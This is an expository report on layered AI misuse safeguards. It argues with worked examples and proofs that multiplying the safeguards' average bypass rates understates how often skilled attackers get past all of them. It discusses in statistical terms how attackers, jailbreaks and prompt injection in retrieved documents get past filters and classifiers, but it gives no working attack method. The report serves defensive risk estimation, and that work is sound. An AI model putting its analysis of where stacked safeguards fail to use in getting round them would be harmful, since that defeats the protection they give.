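# How differences in attacker skill make AI safeguards fail together

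## Layered safeguards and the rule that multiplies their bypass rates

Companies that offer large AI models to the public train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as writing malware or planning a biological attack. This training sometimes fails, so developers add further checks around the model, and someone who wants a harmful answer has to get past all of them.

A safeguard, or layer, is one mechanism that must fail before a harmful request succeeds. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), production systems combine several layers: an input filter, a guard model (a second AI model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe), sometimes a probe that reads the main model's internal activity, and sometimes an intervention while the model generates text.

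A simple stack has an input filter, the model's own refusals and an output classifier. The filter screens the user's message before the model receives it. If the message gets through, the model may still refuse. If the model answers, the classifier screens the answer before the user gets it. An attack succeeds only if it gets past all three. But any layer can also block a legitimate request by mistake, and adding layers blocks more of them, as Yang notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of the checks that screen an AI agent's actions before they run. A developer therefore has reason to ask how much protection another layer would add.

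Engineers call the strategy of layering safeguards defence in depth, and nuclear power is the usual example. The standard illustration is James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. The strategy is now well established in AI safety. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that Google DeepMind appeals to it in describing its approach to misuse and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles.

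### Bypass rates

An attempt bypasses a safeguard when it gets past it, even if the safeguard had no bearing on that attempt. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a paper on cyber defence, likewise defines failure probability as the chance that a defence "fails or is irrelevant". Irrelevance can matter a great deal. In an illustrative calculation by Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, harmful instructions in a retrieved document succeed 80% of the time against the model alone. They still succeed 76% of the time with an input classifier in front of the model, because the classifier does not screen retrieved material.

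A safeguard's average bypass rate, which statisticians call the marginal rate, is the share of attempts by the whole attacker population that get past it. The joint bypass rate is the share that get past every safeguard.

A risk estimate needs the joint bypass rate, because an attempt ends in a harmful answer only if it gets past every safeguard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), for instance, gives a method for turning safeguard evaluations into an estimate of expected harm, which a developer can compare with a threshold. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence is completed, and the size of the harm. If the joint bypass rate is one factor in that probability and is estimated ten times too low,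 the risk estimate will also be ten times too low.

A layer's average bypass rate covers all attempts, including those that an earlier layer would have stopped. In a live system, an output classifier receives only what the filter and the model have let through, so the bypass rate measured there is not its average rate. To measure the average rate, a tester has to switch off the earlier layers and run the classifier on every attempt.

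### The product rule

Researchers normally evaluate each safeguard alone, as Alotaibi and Ahmed observe. This gives an average bypass rate for each one. The obvious way to estimate the joint bypass rate is the product rule, which multiplies these averages. If two layers each let through 5% of attempts, the rule gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

It helps to do this with counts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 500 get past the first layer. The second layer lets through 5%, and 5% of 500 is 25, which is 0.25% of the original 10,000. But the 5% figure for the second layer describes all 10,000 attempts, and the calculation applies it to a particular 500, the ones that have already beaten a safeguard. Write A for a bypass of the first layer and B for a bypass of the second. What holds without any assumption is

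P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is the bypass rate of the second layer among attempts that passed the first. The product rule puts P(B) in its place. That substitution is correct when A and B are independent, meaning that a bypass of one layer leaves the chance of bypassing the other unchanged. (Some texts use the name "product rule" for the exact identity above. Here it means only the shortcut.)

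If two layers each have an average bypass rate of 5%, the joint rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%. It would be zero if nothing that passed the first layer passed the second, and 5% if the same 500 attempts beat both. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), which proposes a control architecture for generative AI, proves more generally that unless the layers fail independently, the only guaranteed ceiling on the joint rate is the smallest of the single rates. The 0.25% found by multiplying the two rates is therefore near the bottom of the possible range, and the true rate could be up to twenty times higher.

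Adding layers widens the gap between how often all of them fail if their failures are independent and how often they do if their failures coincide. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they always coincide, which means nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai are writing about techniques for aligning AI systems rather than safeguards against misuse, but the same arithmetic applies.

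### Why risk models invite multiplication

Part of the rule's appeal comes from two standard tools of risk analysis. A fault tree traces an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree maps the sequences that could follow a triggering event.

Fault trees and event trees for a stack of safeguards both involve multiplying probabilities. The fault tree has "harmful answer delivered" at the top, and below it an AND gate, which requires every safeguard to fail. The standard calculation for an AND gate with independent inputs is to multiply their probabilities. The event tree begins with a harmful request and forks at each safeguard, and the probability of any path is the product of the branch probabilities along it.

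Multiplying along a path in a tree is exact if each fork shows the probability of getting past that layer for requests that have already got past the earlier ones. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ask experts for the probability of success at each main step of a cyberattack given success at the step before, and then multiply these probabilities. The result can be wrong if an analyst instead uses average rates from separate tests, and the tree looks the same either way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues' methodology paper raises a related concern, warning that simple ways of combining probabilities in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) often rest on problematic assumptions that the arguments are independent.

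### Where the rule appears

The product rule appears in recent writing on AI safeguards both as an unqualified claim and as an explicit assumption. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), which proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots, first states that the probability of every layer failing "is the product of each layer's individual failure probability". Patil then allows for correlated failures, but still expects layering to cut the chance of a successful attack by one to two orders of magnitude compared with a single layer.

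Darapaneni and colleagues are more explicit. They complain that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and they calculate it by multiplying the layers' miss rates, noting that this assumes independence. In their example, which uses invented figures to show the method, the model refuses 60% of attacks of a certain kind, the input classifier stops 70% and the output filter stops 50%. The attacker's chance of success is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. In the same chapter, they list ways the independence assumption breaks down, but defend the arithmetic as a starting point because it shows which attacks have only one control against them. That seems a fair use of it, though a much weaker one than reading 6% as a forecast.

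In other places the rule is the reason for stacking safeguards. Yang describes the checks on agent actions as "stacked on the assumption that their errors multiply". One set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions in Yang's collection and one AI judge missed 10.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would miss about 1.4%. Yang's measurements roughly match that prediction for this pair but contradict it for pairs of AI judges. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise find practical guidance that recommends stacking and gives as its reason that different defences probably make uncorrelated mistakes. They write the rate at which attacks bypass both of two layers as the product of the layers' average bypass rates plus a term that grows with the correlation between the bypasses, so the product rule holds when that correlation is zero.

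Several of these authors distrust the independence assumption, mostly because safeguards can share flaws. Eslamimehr calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure fail together. Darapaneni and colleagues worry about two classifiers from the same model family, or two that both handle a language badly. The natural remedy is to build safeguards that have less in common, but this is incomplete because shared flaws are not the only reason two bypasses can be correlated.

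### Independent in each group, dependent overall

Two events can be independent under each set of conditions without being independent overall. Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, live on opposite sides of a city and travel to work separately by different routes. Each has a 10% chance of being late on a dry day and a 60% chance on a snowy day. Once the weather is known, whether Ana is late gives no information about whether Ben is.

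Of 1,000 working days, 800 are dry and 200 are snowy. Ana is late on 80 of the dry days and 120 of the snowy ones, so her average rate is 20%. Ben is late equally often on each kind of day. The product rule predicts that both will be late on 4% of days, or 40 days. But on dry days both are late 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), or 8 days, and on snowy days both are late 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), or 72 days. The total is 80 days, twice the prediction.

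Multiplying Ana's and Ben's lateness rates gave the correct chance that both were late within each kind of weather, but not for the year as a whole. Ben is late on 40% of the days when Ana is late, against 20% of days overall, because the days when Ana is late are more likely to be snowy, and snow makes Ben late. A manager who saw only the attendance sheet, which doesn't record snow, might wrongly suspect that they share a ride to work.

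Statisticians say that the two events are conditionally independent given the weather. In general, A and B are conditionally independent given some fact Z when

P(A and B given Z) = P(A given Z) × P(B given Z)

for every value that Z can take. Plain independence is the same equation with Z left out, and neither property implies the other. For safeguards, the conditional independence that matters is this one: for an attacker of known skill, passing one safeguard does not change the chance of passing another.

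The choice of Z matters a good deal. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), which models intrusion detection in computer systems, multiplies the miss rates of its layers, assuming they are independent given that an attack is under way. That condition separates attacks from harmless traffic but doesn't distinguish between attackers, so across attackers it amounts to assuming plain independence, which is in doubt.

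Eslamimehr instead conditions on the absence of a common fault that degrades every layer at once. Suppose such a fault is present 1% of the time and that two layers otherwise miss 5% each, independently. The ceiling on the joint miss rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25%, compared with 0.25% without the fault. Adding layers cannot bring that ceiling below 1%. The fault plays the same role as snow in the example, but it is still a property of the safeguards.

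### One attacker, one attempt

Until repeated attempts are introduced, this report assumes that each attacker makes exactly one attempt, a single harmful request that faces the whole stack. The share of attempts that succeed is then also the share of attackers who succeed, and persistent attackers don't count more than others in the averages. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* similarly separates the effect of layering from the effect of repeated attempts. Its formula for the chance of at least one success in N attempts against n defences, each of which fails with probability p, is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. When N = 1, this reduces to pⁿ, the product rule for n equal layers.

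The same request also has to be tested at every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against testing each safeguard with attacks tailored to it and then comparing the lists of what got through. That comparison shows whether the same kinds of harmful request can get past each safeguard, but not whether one message can get past them all.

Suppose two safeguards share no training data, blind spots or faults, and for any particular attacker, bypassing one is independent of bypassing the other. Attackers still range in skill from novices to experts, and average bypass rates don't show those differences. Does multiplying the averages still give the rate at which attackers bypass both safeguards?

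## Why a mix of novices and experts makes safeguards fail together

Multiplying two safeguards' average bypass rates underestimates the chance that both fail whenever attackers who do well against one also tend to do well against the other. This happens even if the two bypasses are independent for each attacker.

### Counting the attackers

Suppose 100,000 attackers each make one attempt against a system with two safeguards. Of these, 95,000 are novices, who have a 2% chance of passing each safeguard, and 5,000 are experts, who have a 60% chance. Within each group, passing one safeguard is independent of passing the other. The figures are illustrative, and the counts are expected values.

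| | Novices | Experts | All attackers | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an attempt | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Pass the first safeguard | 1,900 | 3,000 | 4,900 | 61% |
| Pass both safeguards | 38 | 1,800 | 1,838 | 98% |

The first safeguard lets through 4,900 people, so its average bypass rate is 4.9%. The second safeguard is as hard as the first for each group, so its average rate is also 4.9%. The product rule predicts a joint bypass rate of 0.049 × 0.049, or 0.24%, which is 240 people.

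The true number comes from applying the second safeguard to each group separately. The safeguard lets through 2% of the 1,900 novices, or 38, and 60% of the 3,000 experts, or 1,800. In total, 1,838 attackers get past both safeguards, so the joint bypass rate is 1.838%, more than seven times the prediction.

As with Ana and Ben, multiplying the chances of passing each safeguard works within each group but not for the two groups combined, because nobody in the example has a 4.9% chance of passing a safeguard.

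A tester could not spot the problem from the two averages either. If all 100,000 attackers were alike and each had a 4.9% chance of getting past each safeguard, the tester would measure the same two rates, but the estimate of 240 people getting a harmful answer would be correct. In the mixed population, about 1,600 more people get one.

Statisticians have long known that mixing groups can have this effect. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives an example from heredity, in which children are no more likely to have an attribute if their parent has it, within either the male line or the female line. In the mixed records, however, 43% of the children of parents with the attribute have it too, against 24% of the other children. The textbook calls this association "illusory" because it comes entirely from the link between the attribute and being male. That word could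 mislead when applied to safeguards. Neither safeguard affects the other, but the 1,838 attackers still succeed, and a risk estimate has to count them.

### How the first safeguard changes who reaches the second

In this example, the first safeguard also selects for skill. It stops nearly all the novices but fewer than half of the experts, so the second safeguard faces a much more capable group. Experts make up 5% of the attackers who arrive, 61% of those who pass the first safeguard, and 98% of those who pass both.

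This is why the second safeguard's bypass rate rises from 4.9% among all attackers to 37.5% among those who have passed the first (1,838 out of 4,900). Novices still pass it 2% of the time and experts 60% of the time, but most of the attackers now facing it are experts. A third identical safeguard would face a group that is 98% experts, and 58.8% of that group would pass. The rate can't rise above 60%, because that is the rate for experts alone.

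At the start there is one expert for every 19 novices. An expert is 30 times as likely as a novice to pass a safeguard (60% against 2%), so each safeguard multiplies the odds that a remaining attacker is an expert by 30. After one safeguard there are 30 experts for every 19 novices, and after two there are 900 for every 19. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, applied to the evidence that the attacker got through.

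Being blocked is also evidence about an attacker's skill, though weaker evidence than getting through. Of the 95,100 attackers the first safeguard blocks, only 2,000 are experts. If a tester ran those blocked attempts through the second safeguard, about 3.2% would get through, which is below that safeguard's average.

In the example, the exact identity P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) is 0.049 × 0.375, which gives the correct 1.838%. The product rule uses 0.049 in place of 0.375. The second safeguard in the example works properly and shares no flaw with the first, but it still passes more than a third of what reaches it. A developer who saw that rate might suspect a malfunction or a shared flaw.

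### The term that the product rule leaves out

The size of the error has an exact formula. Attacker skill here means whatever property of an attacker determines their chance of bypassing each safeguard. Usually nobody has recorded it. An attacker of skill s bypasses the first safeguard with probability a(s) and the second with probability b(s). Under conditional independence, this attacker bypasses both with probability a(s) × b(s).

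Now draw an attacker at random and call that attacker's skill S. Let E stand for an average over the whole attacker population. The average bypass rates are P(A) = E[a(S)] and P(B) = E[b(S)], and the joint bypass rate is E[a(S) × b(S)]. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging that definition gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(a(S), b(S)).

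So the joint bypass rate is the product of the two average bypass rates plus the covariance, across attackers, of the two skill-specific bypass rates. The covariance is positive when attackers with an above-average chance of bypassing one safeguard tend to have an above-average chance of bypassing the other. The product rule is correct only when the covariance is zero.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the same identity to two intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for hostile activity, but averages over attacks instead of attackers. In its idealised model, the two detectors miss any specific attack independently, but their failures on the next, unknown attack are not independent because some attacks are harder for both to detect. The identity comes from research on software reliability, where *Modelling software design diversity*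 (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the assumption of independent failures between versions of a program has proved untenable.

When the attackers are novices and experts, the covariance is simple enough to work out by hand. Each group is a skill tier, meaning that its members share the same bypass rates. Let w be the experts' share of the population, e₁ and e₂ the experts' bypass rates at the two safeguards, and n₁ and n₂ the novices' rates. The average rate at the first safeguard is w × e₁ + (1 − w) × n₁. An expert's rate is above that average by (1 − w)(e₁ − n₁), and a novice's is below it by w(e₁ − n₁). The same holds at the second safeguard with e₂ and n₂.

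Covariance is also the average product of such deviations. Experts contribute w × (1 − w)² × (e₁ − n₁)(e₂ − n₂). Novices contribute (1 − w) × w² × (e₁ − n₁)(e₂ − n₂), which is positive as well because both of their deviations are negative. Adding the two gives

Cov = w(1 − w)(e₁ − n₁)(e₂ − n₂).

In the example, the term that the product rule omits is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.0160. This is more than six times as large as the product of the averages, 0.0024. Adding the two gives 0.0184, which matches the head count.

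Researchers often report the link between two yes-or-no events as phi, their correlation, which is 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always happen together. Phi is the covariance divided by the square root of P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B)). Here that is 0.0160 / 0.0466, or 0.34. Because bypasses are rare in this population, even a correlation that many people would call moderate adds 1.6 percentage points to a product, P(A)P(B), of only 0.24%.

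Real attackers vary in skill even within a tier, and Littlewood and Strigini's paper has a version of the identity that deals with this. They divide attacks into types, multiply the two miss rates within each type, and add a covariance for the variation that remains within it. That covariance is zero if at least one of the two detectors is equally good against every attack of the type. Grouping attackers into coarse tiers can therefore hide part of the effect. Suppose half of the 5,000 experts pass each safeguard 40% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. Their average is still 60%, so no average bypass rate changes. But 400 of the weaker experts and 1,600 of the stronger ones now pass both safeguards, which is 200 more than the 1,800 we get by treating all the experts as alike.

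### A proof for any range of skill

The two-tier formula gives a positive covariance whenever experts are more likely than novices to bypass each safeguard. With any number of tiers, or with skill that varies continuously, the covariance cannot be negative if each bypass rate rises or stays flat as skill increases.

The proof compares two attackers. Draw both at random from the population, independently of each other. Let the first have bypass rates a and b at the two safeguards, and the second a′ and b′. If the first attacker is more skilled, a − a′ and b − b′ are both zero or positive. If the second is more skilled, both differences are zero or negative. Either way

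(a − a′)(b − b′) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out the left-hand side gives ab + a′b′ − ab′ − a′b. Now take averages over all possible pairs. The terms ab and a′b′ each average to the joint bypass rate, since each one concerns a single attacker who faces both safeguards. The mixed terms take one rate from each attacker. Because the two draws are independent, each mixed term averages to P(A) × P(B). So

2 × P(A and B) − 2 × P(A) × P(B) ≥ 0,

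and dividing by two shows that the joint bypass rate is at least the product of the averages.

In the running example, a pair of attackers contributes to the covariance only if it contains one novice and one expert, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. In those pairs, the product of the differences is 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.3364. Half of 0.095 × 0.3364 is 0.0160, the same covariance as before.

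This result is Chebyshev's association inequality, also called his integral inequality. It differs from the better-known Chebyshev inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Chebyshev inequality* entry dates it to 1882. *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality* (Jakubowski, 2020) gives the proof by two independent draws and shows that equality holds only if one of the two functions is constant, apart from cases with probability zero.

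The product rule is therefore exact, given the other assumptions, only if at least one safeguard is equally hard for everyone. Suppose the second safeguard in the example let through 4.9% of novices and 4.9% of experts. It would then pass 4.9% of the 4,900 people who reached it, or 240, as the product rule predicts. So two safeguards with the same average bypass rate can add very different amounts of protection behind the same first layer.

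The proof also works without a scale for measuring skill. *Robust interpolation inequalities via Chebyshev-type integral inequalities* (Foghem, 2026) requires only that the two functions be "synchronous", meaning that (a − a′)(b − b′) is never negative for any pair. For attackers, this means that whoever has the better chance of getting past one safeguard must not have the worse chance of getting past the other. If two safeguards rank attackers in opposite orders, the inequality reverses, as *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026) states in its version of the result. The product rule then overestimates the chance that both safeguards fail.

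### More safeguards and more than one kind of skill

The result also holds for longer stacks. Suppose three safeguards have bypass rates a(s), b(s) and c(s) that all rise with skill, and that the three bypasses are independent for an attacker of given skill. The first two safeguards can be treated as one with bypass rate a(s) × b(s), which also rises with skill because a and b are never negative. By the inequality, the chance of passing all three is at least the chance of passing the first two times the average bypass rate of the third. The chance of passing the first two is at least the product of their average rates, so the chance of passing all three is at least the product of all three averages. The same step works for each additional safeguard.

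A single scale of skill may seem too simple. An attacker might be good at disguising the purpose of a request but know little about its subject, so two safeguards might rank attackers differently. Comparing two attackers then no longer shows whether the safeguards tend to fail together, because one attacker can be ahead on one skill and behind on the other.

Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, studied the reliability of systems built from many components. They call a set of random quantities associated if every pair of functions that are non-decreasing in each quantity has a covariance of zero or more. They prove that a single quantity is associated (using Chebyshev's inequality), that independent quantities are associated, and that non-decreasing functions of associated quantities are also associated. They also show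 that the probability that associated yes-or-no events all happen is at least the product of their separate probabilities. The later journal article, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), develops the general theory.

We can apply this to safeguards by treating each bypass as depending on the attacker's skills and on luck, with independent luck at each safeguard. If the skills are independent of one another, the skills and luck together form an associated set. If more of any skill never lowers the chance of a bypass, the bypasses are non-decreasing functions of that set, so they are associated too. The joint rate is then again at least the product of the average rates.

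The bound may be exact, though. If one safeguard tests only the ability to disguise a request, another tests only technical knowledge, and the two abilities are unrelated across attackers, then the covariance is zero and the product rule is correct, however much attackers differ. Whether the rule holds therefore depends on whether the people who are good at beating one safeguard are also good at beating the other.

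Psychologists who design tests use almost the same model, with exam questions in place of safeguards and students in place of attackers. The latent variable is a student's ability, which the examiner can't observe directly. Correct answers to two questions are positively correlated across students because able students tend to get both right. In *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, Holland and Rosenbaum (1986) assume that ability is a single number, that answers are independent given ability, and that higher ability makes correct answers more likely. They prove that these assumptions imply more than a positive overall correlation. With three safeguards, bypasses of the first two also can't be negatively correlated among only the attackers who bypassed the third, or among only those who didn't.

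This gives a way to check the model against data, but a positive correlation between two bypasses is only consistent with a single general skill and does not show that there is one. *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2023) shows that several independent abilities can produce the same pattern of non-negative correlations as a single ability. In one example, five questions depend on one ability and five on an unrelated one, and most of the usual checks can't rule out a single ability. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the correlation between two questions within groups of people who did equally well on the remaining questions. With only two safeguards, there are no remaining results to group by.

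### What the proof assumes

The basic argument assumes that, among attackers of the same skill, bypassing one safeguard is independent of bypassing the other. It also assumes that neither bypass rate falls as skill increases, and that both averages describe the same population of attackers, each making one attempt. It would not apply, for example, if one safeguard's average was measured on professional testers and the other's on ordinary users.

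Independence at each skill level is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, but its failure doesn't necessarily make the product rule accurate. If two safeguards also share a flaw, the joint bypass rate increases by the average covariance between passing one and passing the other among attackers of equal skill. Suppose a shared flaw raised the experts' chance of passing both safeguards from 36% to 45% while their chance of passing each one stayed at 60%. Another 450 experts would get through, on top of the 1,838 attackers who already do. The covariance could offset the effect of skill only if passing one safeguard made an equally skilled attacker less likely to pass the other.

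The proof does not require the distribution of skill to have a particular shape or the two safeguards to be equally strong. It also does not require anyone to measure skill or say what it consists of. The argument does not rely on the more familiar explanations for joint failure either. In the running example, neither safeguard influences the other, they share no component, and no single jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions) defeats both.

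Suppose a developer replaces the second safeguard with one from another company, trained on different data with a different method. If novices still bypass it 2% of the time and experts 60% of the time, the covariance is still 0.0160. Removing shared flaws can eliminate the extra 450 successful attackers, but the other 1,838 remain. To reduce that number, the developer has to lower the experts' bypass rate or find a safeguard whose difficulty depends on something other than the skill used to bypass the first.

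## How far the product of average rates understates joint bypass

The understatement factor is the true joint bypass rate divided by the product of the average rates. A factor of 1 means the product rule is correct. In the running example, the factor is 1.838% divided by 0.240%, or about 7.7. Yang computes the same ratio for pairs of checks on agent actions and calls it the coupling ratio.

### Two equally strong layers

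Suppose an attacker of skill s has the same chance, q(s), of getting past either safeguard, so both safeguards have the same average bypass rate, m. The joint rate is the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two skill-specific rates. When those two rates are equal, their covariance is the variance of q(S), which is the average squared distance between an attacker's bypass rate and m. Dividing the joint rate by m² gives

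understatement factor = 1 + Var(q(S)) / m².

The fraction is the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the average. In the running example, attackers' bypass rates have a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points and an average of 4.9%. Their ratio is 2.58, and its square is about 6.66. Adding 1 gives a factor of 7.66.

The same variance term governs how often versions of a program fail together, since inputs vary in difficulty just as attackers vary in skill. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the problem gets worse as difficulty varies more, and "everything depends upon a key variance term".

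Testers more often report a correlation than a variance. For two equally strong layers, phi is the variance of q(S) divided by m(1 − m), so the factor is also

understatement factor = 1 + phi × (1 − m) / m.

The table holds phi at 0.1, a correlation that many people would call weak.

| Average bypass rate of each layer | Joint rate by the product rule | True joint rate | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
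| 50% | 25% | 27.5% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.725% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.109% | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 100.9 |

The same correlation barely affects the joint bypass rate of two weak safeguards, but it makes the product rule understate that rate by a factor of a hundred for two safeguards with very low average bypass rates. When the average rate m falls tenfold, the product m² falls a hundredfold, while the term that the product rule omits, phi × m(1 − m), falls only about tenfold. The omitted term therefore makes up a growing share of the joint rate.

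Among attackers who have passed the first safeguard, the second safeguard's bypass rate is m + phi × (1 − m). Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado, in *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution*, use this relation for companies that default on their debts. With phi at 0.1, the second safeguard's bypass rate among these attackers can't fall below 10%, however low its average bypass rate is. If a developer cut both safeguards' average bypass rates from 1% to 0.1%, the product of the averages would fall a hundredfold, but with phi still at 0.1, the joint rate would fall by a factor of about 11.

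Phi can change when safeguards improve, though. If every attacker's bypass rates in the running example fell tenfold, the true joint rate and the product would both fall a hundredfold. The factor would still be 7.7, but phi would drop from 0.34 to 0.03.

Suppose instead that the improvement works only against novices, whose bypass rate falls from 2% to 0.2% while experts still pass each safeguard 60% of the time. Each safeguard's average rate falls from 4.9% to 3.2%, and the product falls from 0.24% to 0.10%. A developer relying on the product would conclude that successful attacks had fallen by more than half. But the true joint rate falls only from 1.838% to 1.800%, which is 38 fewer people out of 100,000, and the understatement factor rises to 17.7.

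When two safeguards have different average bypass rates p₁ and p₂, dividing Alotaibi and Ahmed's expression for the joint rate by p₁p₂ gives a factor of 1 + phi × √[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (p₁p₂)]. The joint rate can't exceed the smaller average, so the factor can't exceed 1 divided by the larger average. In the running example, this maximum is 1/0.049, or 20.4.

### More than two layers

The error grows quickly as a developer adds layers. This table extends the running example to four identical ones.

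| Layers | Joint rate by the product rule | True joint rate | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.240% | 1.838% | 7.7 |
| 3 | 0.0118% | 1.081% | 92 |
| 4 | 0.00058% | 0.648% | about 1,120 |

With four layers, the product rule predicts fewer than one success among 100,000 attackers, and 648 attackers succeed.

Each added layer multiplies the understatement factor by the layer's bypass rate among the attackers who reach it, divided by its average bypass rate. This ratio is 7.7 for the second layer, 12.0 for the third, and 12.2 for each later layer. From the third layer on, almost all attackers who reach a layer are experts, so their bypass rate is close to 60%, but the product rule still uses the 4.9% average. The factor therefore grows roughly geometrically.

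An attacker who bypasses each of k equally strong layers with probability q gets past all of them with probability qᵏ. For any mix of skills, the joint rate is the average of qᵏ over attackers. The understatement factor is that average divided by mᵏ, where m is the average of q.

Lenders use the same mathematics to estimate how many borrowers will default together. *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios* (Doria, Luciano and Semeraro, 2022) treats borrowers' defaults as independent once their shared probability of default is known. The chance that k given borrowers all default is then the average of the kth power of that probability, and the covariance between two defaults is the variance of that probability. Using data on Taiwanese credit card holders, Doria, Luciano and Semeraro find that a standard regression underestimates both the dependence between borrowers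 and the losses on the portfolio.

### How the expert share changes the factor

The running example assumes that 5% of attackers are experts, but an analyst will rarely know the true share. This table shows how much the result depends on that share, with the two groups' bypass rates still at 2% and 60% and the number of layers back to two.

| Experts' share | Average rate of each layer | Joint rate by the product rule | True joint rate | Understatement factor |
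|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.067% | 0.400% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 4.9% | 0.240% | 1.838% | 7.7 |
| 10% | 7.8% | 0.608% | 3.636% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 31% | 9.61% | 18.02% | 1.9 |

The factor is largest when a small share of attackers are experts, and it falls as that share shrinks or grows. If nearly all attackers are novices, the average rate is close to the novices' rate and describes most attackers well. If half are experts, the average is already high, so the second safeguard's true bypass rate can't be many times higher.

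The product rule can miss many successful attackers even when it is off by a small factor. At a 50% share, it is off by less than a factor of two but misses about 8,400 successful attackers in every 100,000. At a 1% share, it is off by a factor of six but misses about 330.

It is possible to find the largest factor for two equally strong layers when every attacker's bypass rate lies somewhere between n and e. For any rate q in that range, (e − q)(q − n) is zero or positive. Multiplying out gives q² ≤ (n + e)q − ne. Averaging over attackers and dividing by m² then gives

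understatement factor ≤ (n + e)/m − ne/m².

The right-hand side is largest when m = 2ne/(n + e), where it equals (n + e)²/(4ne). With rates between 2% and 60%, that maximum is 8.0.

The error is largest only if every attacker has either the lowest bypass rate or the highest, with a share n/(n + e) at the highest. Here that share is 3.2%, at which equal numbers of novices and experts get past the first safeguard. The running example, at 7.7, is close to the worst case for its range of bypass rates. A population with many attackers of middling skill would produce a smaller error.

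The maximum factor by which the product understates joint bypass depends only on the ratio between the highest and lowest rates. If the best attackers are twice as likely as the worst to pass a safeguard, the factor is at most 1.125, a difference too small to detect in most risk estimates. It is at most 3.0 for a tenfold difference and 25.5 for a hundredfold one. For large differences, the maximum is roughly a quarter of the ratio.

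The bound does not help if some attackers have no chance of success, because n is then zero and the ratio is infinite. Suppose 900,000 people who could never pass either safeguard join the 100,000 attackers in the example. The number who get through both is still 1,838, but each safeguard's average rate falls to 0.49%, so multiplying the rates gives an estimate of 24 successes instead of 240. The factor rises to 77, even though the safeguards have not changed. An analyst who averages over everyone who types a harmful request will therefore find lower rates, and make a larger error by multiplying them, than one who counts only serious attackers.

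### Skill that varies smoothly

Real attackers probably don't fall into two neat groups. A common alternative is the beta distribution, a family of smooth curves for a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a bypass rate. The average rate and phi are enough to determine the curve. Nicola and Goyal (1990) proposed the resulting model of joint failures in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, where they applied it to programs that fail together. Doria and colleagues report that credit analysts use it often.

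If the average bypass rate is 5% and phi is 0.1, half the attackers have a rate below about 2%, while about one in twenty has a rate above 20%. There are attackers at every level in between, so no line separates novices from experts.

For this model Mori and colleagues give the chance of one more default after i defaults. For safeguards, the bypass rate of the next layer among attackers who have passed i layers is

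[m(1 − phi) + i × phi] / [1 + (i − 1) × phi].

The second layer lets through 14.5% of the attacks that reach it, and the third lets through 22.3%. The joint bypass rate for two layers is 5% × 14.5%, or 0.725%, and multiplying by 22.3% gives 0.161% for three. The product rule predicts 0.25% and 0.0125%, which understates joint bypass by factors of 2.9 and 12.9. With phi at 0.3, the second and third layers let through 33.5% and 48.8% of the attacks that reach them, and the factors rise to 6.7 and 65.

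The error does not depend on a sharp split between two groups. If we replace the novices and experts in the running example with a beta distribution that has the same average and phi, the factor for two layers stays at 7.7, because the average and phi determine it. The factor for three layers is 84 instead of 92, and for four it is about 1,070 instead of about 1,120.

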